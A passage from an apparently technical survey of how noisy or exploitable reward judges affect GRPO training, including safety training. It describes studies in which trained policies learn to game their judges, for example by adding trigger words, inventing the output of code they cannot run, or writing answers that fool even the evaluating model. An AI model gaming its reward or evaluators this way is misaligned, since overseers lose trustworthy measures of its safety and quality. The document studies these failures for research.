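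A safety judge scores each answer separately, so its random errors should look more like single-answer flips than whole-group ones. The headline tolerance of 20 or 40% comes from flipping whole groups, which is the gentler design. Rad and colleagues flipped single answers, and training with a judge whose error rates were 0.20 and 0.10 gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 for clean rewards.

Losses under single-answer flips can be much larger. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues saw losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used a fixed number of passes through the data and a drift penalty, but no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy score by about 6 points, so some of the loss may come from the training set-up.

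None of these flips closely imitates a real judge. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted their results, a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 0.871, against 0.900 with the real tests. A 4-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 0.704, and the policy then got worse while the judge's scores for it went up. Both judges correctly marked over 90% of the tests that a program passed, but the smaller one also marked more failed tests as passes. With only one run per judge, the cause is uncertain, but random error would not make the true score fall while the judged score rises.

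### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a trainer can try to undo their effect, and Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces each score $r$ with $(r-e_{\text{pass}})/J$, which on average equals the true reward. For a judge with a false-pass rate of 0.12 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, a pass becomes 1.13 and a flag becomes −0.15. Safe answers then average exactly 1 and harmful ones 0.

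The corrected scores are a shifted and rescaled copy of the original ones, so normalising them in GRPO would give the same update as with no correction. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the objective, in place of the normalised advantages.

The forward correction weights each answer instead. An accepted answer gets a weight of $e_{\text{alarm}}$ (here 0.10) and a rejected one gets $e_{\text{alarm}}-1$ (here −0.90). Safe answers then average zero and harmful ones average $-J$, or −0.78, so training pushes harmful answers down and on average leaves safe ones alone. This correction needs only the false-alarm rate. The backward correction divides by $J$, so it magnifies every remaining error when the judge is poor. At $J=0.3$, it multiplies the spread of the scores by more than three.

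Neither method can identify which verdicts were wrong, and both correct the average update but leave the random scatter in place. With real checkers, the gains are moderate. Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward, and El Mansouri and colleagues gained at most 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming with a related method. Uncorrected noise can also hurt performance outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the experiments by Cai and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a science test.

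The forward correction would be hard to apply to a safety judge because it requires measuring the false-alarm rate. Cai and colleagues do this during training by sending a sample of the rejected answers to a second, small checker and counting how many it accepts. They treat the answers the first checker accepted as truly correct. That is reasonable for a strict comparison with an answer key, which rarely accepts a wrong answer, but not for a judge that passes 12% of harmful replies. Both corrections also assume random error. The forward correction failed on wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes, even when the trainers knew the true rates, and no study in the survey tested either correction on errors that a model can learn to trigger.

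### A safety judge, worked through

I apply the theory to safety training using the same judge, whose false-pass rate of 0.12 and false-alarm rate of 0.10 give a $J$ of 0.78. I assume that GRPO uses groups of eight and that the judge's errors on different answers are independent. The table shows results for one prompt as the model gets safer. The gap is the expected difference in advantage between safe and harmful answers, as a share of the difference a perfect judge would give.

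| Share of answers that are safe | Gap, very large groups | Gap, groups of eight | Groups of eight that produce an update | Of those, groups with only safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 78% | 99% | 0.2% |
| 75% | 74% | 76% | 94% | 6% |
| 95% | 49% | 70% | 70% | 54% |
| 99% | 25% | 69% | 60% | 88% |

When half the answers are safe, the judge gives 78% of the perfect signal with hardly any wasted updates, as the simple theory suggests. When 95% are safe, the large-group formula gives 49%. The judge then passes 86.1% of answers, so the standard deviation of its rewards is 0.346 and the normalized gap between safe and unsafe answers is $0.78/0.346$, or about 2.25. A perfect judge would pass 95%, with a standard deviation of 0.218 and a gap of 4.59.

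Random error shrinks the expected gap less in groups of eight, by about 30%, because even a perfect judge has nothing to compare in the two-thirds of groups where all eight answers are safe. The large-group figure therefore overstates the loss at the group sizes trainers use.

The last column shows a different problem, which the gap doesn't show. At 95% safe, a perfect judge would cause an update in 34% of groups, and every update would push down a harmful answer. The noisy judge causes updates in 70% of groups, and over half of the updated groups contain no harmful answer. About two-thirds of the answers it flags are safe. The most common of these mistaken updates has a single false alarm, which gives a safe answer an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each. At 99% safe, nearly nine in ten updates come from groups with no harmful answer.

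As training succeeds, a judge with constant error rates affects the model more and more as random rewards would, for good or bad. Its $J$ is still 0.78, and it still penalizes most of the harmful answers that occur, but these become so rare that chance decides most of the updates. If an already safe model improves a little more in this phase, the judge's starting $J$ is poor evidence that the judge caused the improvement.

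The calculation assumes the errors are independent, and they may not be. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xin of a rule-based mathematics checker, whose failures were strongly correlated within groups of eight, although question difficulty may explain some of the correlation. A safety judge that misreads a prompt might likewise flag all eight safe answers to it. The answers would then get equal rewards and have no effect on training, so correlated errors of this kind would produce fewer empty updates than the table shows.

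### Scores that differ by thousandths

Noise can also affect the advantages when every verdict is correct. Suppose the judge returns a probability instead of a yes or no, and gives eight equally good refusals scores of 0.990, 0.991 and so on up to 0.997. Any sensible cut-off would classify all eight as safe. But the mean is 0.9935 and the standard deviation is only 0.0023, so the highest-scoring refusal gets an advantage of about +1.5 and the lowest about −1.5, as large as the advantages that separate safe from harmful answers in an ordinary group. The error rates, and therefore $J$, don't measure this noise, because the judge classified all eight refusals correctly.

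Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but at the usual 0.0001 it doesn't help, since the largest advantage is still 1.46. A constant of 0.01 would reduce that advantage to 0.28 and barely affect groups in which the judge's scores really differ. Dr. GRPO avoids the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation, which leaves the largest difference from the mean at 0.0035.

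Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, ran into this problem while using GRPO to make chat models stop revealing facts about particular people. Some of their rewards used the score of an automatic refusal detector, which they rounded to two decimals so that tiny fluctuations would not turn into advantages. This works when all the scores round to the same number. But in the example above, the five lowest scores become 0.99 and the three highest become 1.00, if 0.995 rounds up. The group therefore still produces an update, with advantages of −0.77 and +1.29 for refusals that were equally safe.

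## The view that errors a model can learn to trigger decide the outcome

On the third view, most judges make errors that depend on features of the answer, such as its wording or layout. A judge that passes a harmful answer because of such a feature will also pass the next answer that has it. Under the theory of random error, by contrast, the judge would probably catch the next similar answer. If the model sometimes writes answers with the feature, training makes them more common, and the false-pass rate rises. In that case, the error rate before training is a poor guide to how the model will behave afterward.

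### Random and systematic errors compared

Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task whose answers a program can always check. They built specific faults into the checker and tracked both true accuracy and the faulty score. Each run used DAPO, a close variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 problems per step.

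The table shows the share of 500 new problems that each model solved in a single attempt after training. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo solved 16.2%.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Half of wrong answers pass at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Half of right answers fail at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
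| Right answers in a common format fail | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Wrong answers within 10% of the true value pass | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Any answer with a certain opening word passes | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Any answer with a certain programming word passes | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, as the theory predicts. But OLMo with random false alarms was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped, so calling the effect a delay understates it.

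Systematic false alarms did little damage because a model can learn to avoid whatever the checker wrongly rejects. In the most extreme test, the checker marked every English answer wrong. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved.

Systematic false passes were much worse. When near misses passed, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50. Nearly all groups then had identical rewards, which gave no training signal, and learning stalled. When the opening word triggered false passes, the models added it, but their arithmetic stayed mostly sound. When the programming word triggered them, the models began writing code that they couldn't run and made up its output. Rewarding a similar habit had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where answers with code tended to be better.

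### Predicting which faults do damage

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured how a perfect checker would score the answers that contain the feature. The conditional advantage of a feature $t$ is

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A^*_i$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers with the feature and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give answer $i$. It is positive if answers with the feature tend to be better than the rest of their group. The researchers trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a checker that passed any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They report four of these runs in detail:

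| Answers containing the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |

A phrase associated with bad answers causes collapse if it is common, but if it is rare, it dies out and does almost no harm. A phrase associated with good answers spreads whether it is common or rare, and accuracy stops rising before it reaches its normal level.

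Gupta and Joshi summarise the rule as the feature's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product doesn't fit these runs. By that rule, the two phrases with positive advantages should be the safest, yet the runs with those phrases each lost more than 20 points, while the run with the rare phrase that had a negative advantage lost about four.

The scoring may explain why frequency matters. An answer with the phrase always scores 1, while the others score 1 only if they are right. At the start, about one answer in six is right, so an answer with the phrase scores about 0.8 points more on average than one without it. Once 90% of the other answers are right, the advantage is only 0.1. A rare phrase can therefore fail to spread, because the model learns the task before the phrase becomes common.

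The checker's average error rate did not predict these results. At the start of the run that ended at 2%, the checker passed at most about 15% of wrong answers and failed no right ones, so its $J$ was at least 0.84. OLMo reached 87.4% with a checker that passed half of all wrong answers at random and had a $J$ of only 0.5. Similarly, when Egashira and colleagues let near misses pass only on one side of the true value, the checker made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the reward then pushed them to guess consistently high or low.

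But the outcome depends on how reliably the feature earns a pass. When the programming word worked only 80% of the time, the models learned after a long delay instead of collapsing. At 50%, they did not exploit it and learned almost normally.

The results also depend on what the model tends to write. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced the programming word during training, so that fault had no effect on it. But it did worse than the base models under the opening-word fault and collapsed under most of the near-miss rules. Safety training usually starts from instruction-tuned models, so the mild outcomes in base models may not carry over.

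The main pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and on a 32-billion-parameter model. All the faults were hand-made, though, and the task was arithmetic.

### Wrong labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

False passes can also come from errors the model already makes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined this using the labels behind Shao and colleagues' incorrect reward. Those labels were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers, and they had produced nearly as large a gain as correct labels.

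Zhu and Kang argue that the comparison overstated the model's tolerance because some of the "wrong" labels were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and sometimes the checking program had missed that two forms of an answer were equivalent. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a symbolic program and GPT-5 to compare the labels with these lists. They removed the 16.4% of labels that matched a valid answer, which left 12,769 problems. Some correct labels may remain, since 8 of the 20 labels in the first hand-checked sample were right. If only 16.4% of the full set were right, a sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct labels about once in 100 tries.

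The model trained on the cleaned set scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on tests drawn from the AIME and AMC competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for filling in an answer box. Averaged over the mathematics tests, the gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang tried plain GRPO and five variants meant to be more stable or more robust to noise. The variants scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than the model trained on correct labels.

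The model also received 149% more reward on average when trained on wrong labels than on correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. After training only on wrong labels, it beat the untrained model with one attempt per problem but scored up to 6.1 points lower with several. Training had made it more consistent without widening the range of problems it could solve.

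Removing the correct labels may not explain the whole difference from the earlier result. Zhu and Kang updated the model only once per batch, so clipping had no effect in their runs, though it could have affected those of Shao and colleagues.

Zhu and Kang also object that Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, whereas real checkers usually follow fixed rules and make the same mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results in a similar way, because they treat random flips and labels that follow the model's own errors as different kinds of noise.

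A rough calculation suggests why flipped rewards hurt training more than wrong labels. If the reward for a question is flipped, every right answer fails and every wrong answer passes, so $J$ for that question is −1. With a wrong label, right answers also fail, but only the wrong answers that match the label pass. If 30% of wrong answers match it, $J$ is −0.3. When half of the questions are faulty and all questions are equally hard, the average $J$ is 0 with flipped rewards and +0.35 with wrong labels. This agrees with the experiments, in which the model learned nothing with half the rewards flipped but lost only a few points with half the labels wrong.

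When every label is wrong, $J$ is negative and the theory predicts decline. But the model in Zhu and Kang's experiment improved until about step 200 before it declined. The early gain probably came from format and other habits that nearly any reward can bring out.

The wrong labels didn't cause a full collapse, probably because no single feature earned the reward on every problem. Repeating a mistake earns a reward only on the question where that mistake is the label. Gupta and Joshi therefore classify these labels as errors the model can't exploit, although the higher reward suggests that the model exploited them question by question.

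Zhu and Kang found similar losses from ordinary human error. In a sample of 600 exercises that ask for a database query, they corrected 372 faulty labels. Five large models trained on the corrected labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the original labels.

Safety training with a judge uses no labels, but it could have the same problem if the judge and policy come from the same model family and misjudge the same harmful content. The judge would then tend to pass the kinds of harmful answers the policy is most likely to write.

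### Policies trained against language-model judges

Policies trained against real language-model judges have collapsed onto worthless outputs that the judge accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a yes-or-no judge scored mathematics answers. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed, mostly within about 170 steps. In another study, 94% of the model's outputs became the same text. If half of all runs collapse, there is a one in four chance that neither of two runs will, so one or two good runs are weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

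The collapse is sometimes less visible. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used GRPO to train models on school mathematics, with judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used artificial checkers, but a similar rule works for real judges. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the loophole a policy exploits first depends on how often the policy already writes a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. Together, these two factors identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's false-pass rate alone identified it in 6. Blocking the pattern with the highest false-pass rate changed nothing. Blocking the pattern ranked first by both factors together only delayed exploitation,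 which then moved to another pattern.

All the exploitation in those runs began on hard prompts. GRPO's larger push for responses with the rarer verdict helps explain this, because on a hard prompt a false pass may be the only pass in its group. The equivalent in safety training would be a jailbreak prompt to which the model nearly always gives a harmful answer that the judge catches.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases to see when a policy would find them. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following and health questions. One judge scored the quality of its answers, and a second added a bonus for a stylistic feature unrelated to the user's request. In six of eight runs the model learned to collect the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478, while the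 quality score stalled or fell. In the other two runs it never learned to, probably because it rarely wrote in the rewarded style.

The model began exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers. On the health questions, exploitation began at step 68 for the feature most closely tied to good answers and at step 460 for the one least tied to them. In the worst run, the model's score on a health test fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas training without the bias raised it to 47.4.

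This matters for safety because a judge is likely to learn shortcuts from features that usually accompany safe replies. If the pattern holds, a policy would find those shortcuts early, and safety gains would probably plateau, with answers that look safe but sometimes still contain the harmful content.

### Stronger judges and their limits

Weak judges are one proposed explanation for these failures, and accuracy does matter. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, judges that were right at most 81% of the time left the policy worse than before training, while those right at least 92% of the time improved it. But accuracy on a fixed set of answers is only a rough guide to the result of training.

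Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested judges of different sizes, with and without a written reasoning step before the verdict. They trained these judges to imitate the verdicts of a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which served as the standard. They then trained policies against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps and used the large model to score the results.

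Judges without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The scores that the training judge gave the policies rose to nearly the maximum, while the large model's scores for them fell. A bigger judge delayed the failure, and a penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the large model's scores rose too. Judge accuracy would not have predicted the difference, since the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the large model slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did (87.8 against 85.9 on an agreement scale).

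The policy had learned to write answers that fooled the large model as well, and it did so in all 100 examples the researchers inspected. Rewriting the large model's instructions to guard against this did not work. The answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 scored, the policy, a modified Llama-3.1-8B, ranked above several much stronger models. Reasoning in the training judge had only shifted the errors the policy exploited to those of the judge that measured the result. The large model and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool.

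Another defence is to train the judge on the outputs that have fooled it. Gupta and Joshi report that this reduced the average number of false passes during GRPO from 655 to 42 per run over ten seeds. It also prevented all eight collapses they had seen on two datasets. However, a new search still found inputs that the hardened judges wrongly accepted 9 to 31% of the time, and the experiment used only one pairing of policy and judge. Another hardened judge had a false-pass rate of 0.1% on known attacks, but nobody had trained a policy against it. Only seven studies in the survey test a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

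Occasional use of a trusted checker also helps. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth step, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded, but learned to combine it with correct answers. No perfect checker exists for safety, so people or a much better judge would have to take its place, and the judge may have blind spots of its own.

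### What a rising judge score can mean

In safety training, the trainer can see what share of answers the judge passes. That share may rise because the judge's signal or elicitation has made the model safer. It may also rise because the model has learned to write harmful answers that the judge passes (exploitation), in which case the model may be no safer or even more harmful.

These effects can occur in the same run. With the opening-word fault, Qwen3-1.7B's true accuracy rose from 20.6% to 64.3%, even though the checker could by then barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Comparing the model before and after training would have made the run look successful. Much of the gain needed little information from the reward, because the untrained model reached 53.3% with less random sampling.

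Exploitation of the judge's errors should be strongest on prompts where the model is least safe. If 95% of answers to a prompt are safe and pass, a harmful answer that a yes-or-no judge wrongly passes scores only about 0.05 above average. If 90% are harmful and the judge catches nearly all of them, the same answer scores about 0.9 above average. Training on jailbreaks therefore gives a much larger reward for exploiting the judge than training on plain harmful requests that the model already refuses.

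A judge that returns a probability weakens this protection, because a feature that raises its score by only 0.01 can still become more common, even when all the answers are safe.

Over-refusal can rise even when the judge makes no errors. A judge that checks only for harm is right to pass a refusal of a harmless request, because the refusal harms nobody. The problem arises because the reward leaves out helpfulness, so a more accurate judge of harm would not fix it.

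## Disputed explanations of gains from random rewards

The three views differ first on how to explain the 21 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from coin-toss rewards. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, a reward with $J=0$ does not push a model to improve. If training mostly draws out existing behaviour, the content of the reward may matter little, but something must still favour the model's better behaviours over its worse ones. Researchers have attributed the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, memorised test questions, the strength of the starting model, details of the training set-up, and what the model can use in the prompt. These explanations lead to different expectations about safety training with a poor judge.

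### The average effect of a coin toss

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. When a coin sets the rewards, every answer has the same chance of getting each advantage, so every answer's average advantage is zero. The first update after sampling, which clipping doesn't affect, therefore doesn't push the model in any direction on average. This is true even if most of the model's answers are right, because then most of the rewarded answers and most of the penalised ones are right, as Shao and colleagues point out.

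Individual updates still change the model. A proof in *Probe with Participation Trophies* shows that they have mean zero and a variance that depends on the model, the prompts and the group size. For the same model and prompts, the variance is about 1.76 times as large with groups of four as with groups of eight. Training on random rewards is thus a random walk whose possible directions depend on the model and the prompts.

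A random walk can still change average behaviour, because equal shifts in log-odds don't produce equal changes in probability. Suppose a model answers a harmful request safely 95% of the time, and random updates are equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of a safe answer (the logarithm of the ratio of safe to harmful answers) by 1. The safe-answer rate becomes either 98.1% or 87.5%, which average to 92.8%. For a jailbreak that the model resists only 5% of the time, the same shifts raise the average to 7.2%. In this simplified case, noise moves the average towards 50%, so a large, repeatable gain needs some other cause.

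### What clipping does to random rewards

Shao and colleagues propose clipping as that cause. Its average effect follows from the GRPO objective. Take a token whose probability has changed by a ratio $\rho$ since the policy wrote the answer. If the answer's advantage is $+a$, the token contributes $a\min(\rho,1+\varepsilon)$ to the objective. If the advantage is $-a$, it contributes $-a\max(\rho,1-\varepsilon)$. A fair coin makes the two equally likely, so the average is

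$$\frac{a}{2}\Big[\min(\rho,\,1+\varepsilon)-\max(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon)\Big]$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, both terms equal $\rho$ as long as the ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so they cancel and the objective is flat. Above 1.2 the bracket equals $1.2-\rho$, and below 0.8 it equals $\rho-0.8$, so it becomes more negative as the ratio moves further outside this range. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a fifth, a reward no longer pushes it up, but a penalty still pushes it down. On average, clipping therefore pulls the probability back towards its value under the policy that generated the answers. The formula does not favour likely tokens over unlikely ones.

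The calculation assumes that the answer's own score did not change the ratio. That is reasonable when updates from other prompts changed it, but not when the trainer makes several updates from one batch (Shao and colleagues made eight). The reward then raises the probability of tokens in a rewarded answer, so a high ratio and a positive advantage go together. Clipping stops this increase at the limit but doesn't reverse it.

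In this second case, a slight preference for likely tokens can appear, because unlikely tokens reach the limits much sooner. Raising a token's log-odds by 0.3 increases its probability by about a third if it started at 1%, but by only about 3% if it started at 90%. Suppose clipping stops an unlikely token at 1.2 times its probability in one batch and at 0.8 times its new probability in the next. The token ends at $1.2\times0.8=0.96$ of its original probability, whereas equal and opposite shifts without clipping would roughly have cancelled. Over many batches, probability would move from unlikely tokens to likely ones.

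This rough argument agrees with that of Shao and colleagues. They show mathematically that the expected update is no longer zero once clipping takes effect, and report that clipping raises the probabilities of tokens in the training answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes, then rejects, a weaker version of the argument. Clipping limits changes in a token's probability in proportion to that probability, so a token at 50% can gain ten percentage points before clipping stops it, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. But the likely token can also lose ten points, and a coin-toss reward makes gains and losses equally likely.

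### Training with and without clipping

Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, and in two other set-ups they changed the batch sizes so that each batch of answers was used for only one update. The clipped run gained about 21 points and used more code reasoning, but the unclipped runs did not reproduce this over 650 steps. Unclipped training with other random seeds gave very unstable results, and some runs reached high accuracy by chance. The clipped runs improved at all four reward rates tested. Clipping therefore seems to have made the gain more dependable in their set-up, but a run could succeed without it.

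Chen and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They trained the same model on the same problems, also in groups of 16, using settings from Shao and colleagues. Over several runs with clipping and several without, accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training. One known difference is that Chen and colleagues used their training software's default prompt, which asks for a boxed answer, while Shao and colleagues used the model's official system prompt and added nothing to the question.

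Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the size of the clipping effect. At their settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, so they conclude that clipping provides no useful learning signal. But the bound ignores direction. The unclipped part averages zero under random rewards, so its accumulated effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. The correction may not average zero, and if it were steady, its effect would grow in proportion to the number of updates. A steady correction one-seventeenth as large would match the random part after about $17^2\approx290$ updates. This is the best case for clipping, since the true correction may be much smaller and may not be steady. Still, the bound can't rule out clipping as an explanation, and the evidence against clipping comes mainly from the runs.

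Their measurements of entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers, are more informative. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping, as it would if unlikely tokens were losing probability, but could rise without it. Accuracy improved in some runs with clipping and some without, so greater confidence doesn't explain the gains either. Clipping did prevent training failures. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the updates became extremely large and accuracy dropped sharply.

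According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and others (2025) found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. Oertell's group attributes the reported gains to choices in the training algorithm and how the tests measure accuracy. This more sceptical explanation fits the conflicting results above.

*Reasoning or Memorization?*, by a team led from Fudan University, illustrates a measurement problem. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message, than without it. Training under various rewards mostly restored the accuracy the model already had without the template, which suggests that much of the apparent gain was adjustment to an unfamiliar format. This doesn't settle the matter, because the same team found that random rewards still helped the base Qwen model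 and eventually harmed Llama.

### Memorised test questions

The Fudan team mainly attributes the gains to data contamination, meaning that the model's original training text included the test questions and their solutions. To check this, the team gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often they wrote the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
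| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60% of each question's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the figures were 2% and 1%. The gains that Shao and colleagues measured from random rewards were likewise largest on MATH-500 and smaller on newer tests. This is good evidence that memorization contributed to the gains, but weaker evidence that it explains all of them, since the tests also differ in difficulty.

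The team then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions, so that no model could have seen them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these when the reward was correct. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The team concludes that random rewards only help a model retrieve what it has memorised. However, this test changes the task as well as whether the model could have seen the problems. A better habit, such as switching to code reasoning, can do little to help with a long calculation whose answer is a number like 8586.00036544592. Random rewards could also have failed there because the model had no useful behaviour left to draw out on that task.

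Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. During training, the perplexity of the answers to MATH-500 questions fell, while that of the questions and answers together rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret the pattern in Qwen as evidence of a shortcut from question to stored answer. However, these models were trained on incorrect labels, so the result may not carry over to random rewards.

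They then traced the shortcut to layers 18 to 20 of the network. They restored the original weights in the parts of those layers that researchers associate with stored knowledge. Accuracy on MATH-500 questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards fell from 98% to 86%. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% whichever layers they restored, and questions the model had always answered correctly were also almost unaffected.

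The evidence is not conclusive. Yan and colleagues report that the untrained model already scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions it had supposedly got wrong, so some of those mistakes were probably due to chance or to the prompt. They also treat MinervaMath as contaminated because scores on it changed a lot, although the Fudan team's completion test found almost no sign that Qwen had memorised it.

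A second experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the gain the shortcut explains. Yan and colleagues built a detector for memorised questions and halved the activity of 50 related neurons whenever it fired. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that training had turned from wrong to right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong again. The other 109 stayed right, although halving the neurons' activity may not have fully disabled the shortcut. The detector never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench questions. Yan and colleagues also found small gains on LiveMathBench, on the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that these gains came from better formatting and from abilities the model already had, which leaves some room for elicitation even in the strongest case for memorisation.

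### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more likely to benefit from random rewards because such rewards do them less damage. If $c$ of a group's $G$ answers are correct, a perfect 0-or-1 reward puts the correct answers above the group's mean by a total of $c(G-c)/G$. Chen and colleagues define the damage as the shortfall from this total under random rewards, and they prove that its average is also $c(G-c)/G$. For groups of 16, the average damage is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are.

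The formula doesn't explain why any model would improve. The average damage equals everything a perfect reward would have given, so correct answers receive nothing on average, whatever the model's strength. A model that is right 14 times out of 16 has less average damage only because it had less to gain, and a model that is right twice has the same average damage of 1.75. The formula is more useful for explaining stability. The variance of the damage is a quarter of its average, so it is largest when half the answers are right. This matches what Chen and colleagues saw, which was that training curves were smoother in models with a baseline accuracy near 70% than in those near 50%.

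Chen and colleagues' experiments support a link between model strength and gains from random rewards. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed to make gains like those of the larger Qwen model, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved. When they trained on past AIME problems, which are much harder, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without much improvement over 20 passes through the data, while QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, made steady early gains. Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination does not explain the effect, but they note that both the base model of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the model it learned from show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The small Qwen model may be contaminated too, so its failure to improve suggests that memorised questions are not enough for a gain, but these comparisons don't show that a model can gain without them.

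### Two models trained on the same answers

*Probe with Participation Trophies* provides a cleaner test because it uses arithmetic word problems generated from templates, so a model is unlikely to have memorised any particular answer. It tests two published checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The earlier one is from the end of pre-training, which used mostly web text. The later one is from just after the start of mid-training, when the developers switched to a more selective mix that included school mathematics problems. Before any random rewards, the earlier checkpoint solved 2.5% of 200 held-out problems and the later one solved 13.5%.

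Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, so both learned from the same text with the same rewards. They ran each of the four combinations 16 times, for 500 updates per run.

| Source of the answers | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
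| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from both sets of answers. The number of right answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both models, so it can't explain this difference. Chen and colleagues' account may still explain why the later checkpoint's own answers produced larger average gains than the earlier one's, but it needs an addition to explain why the same training material affected the two models differently.

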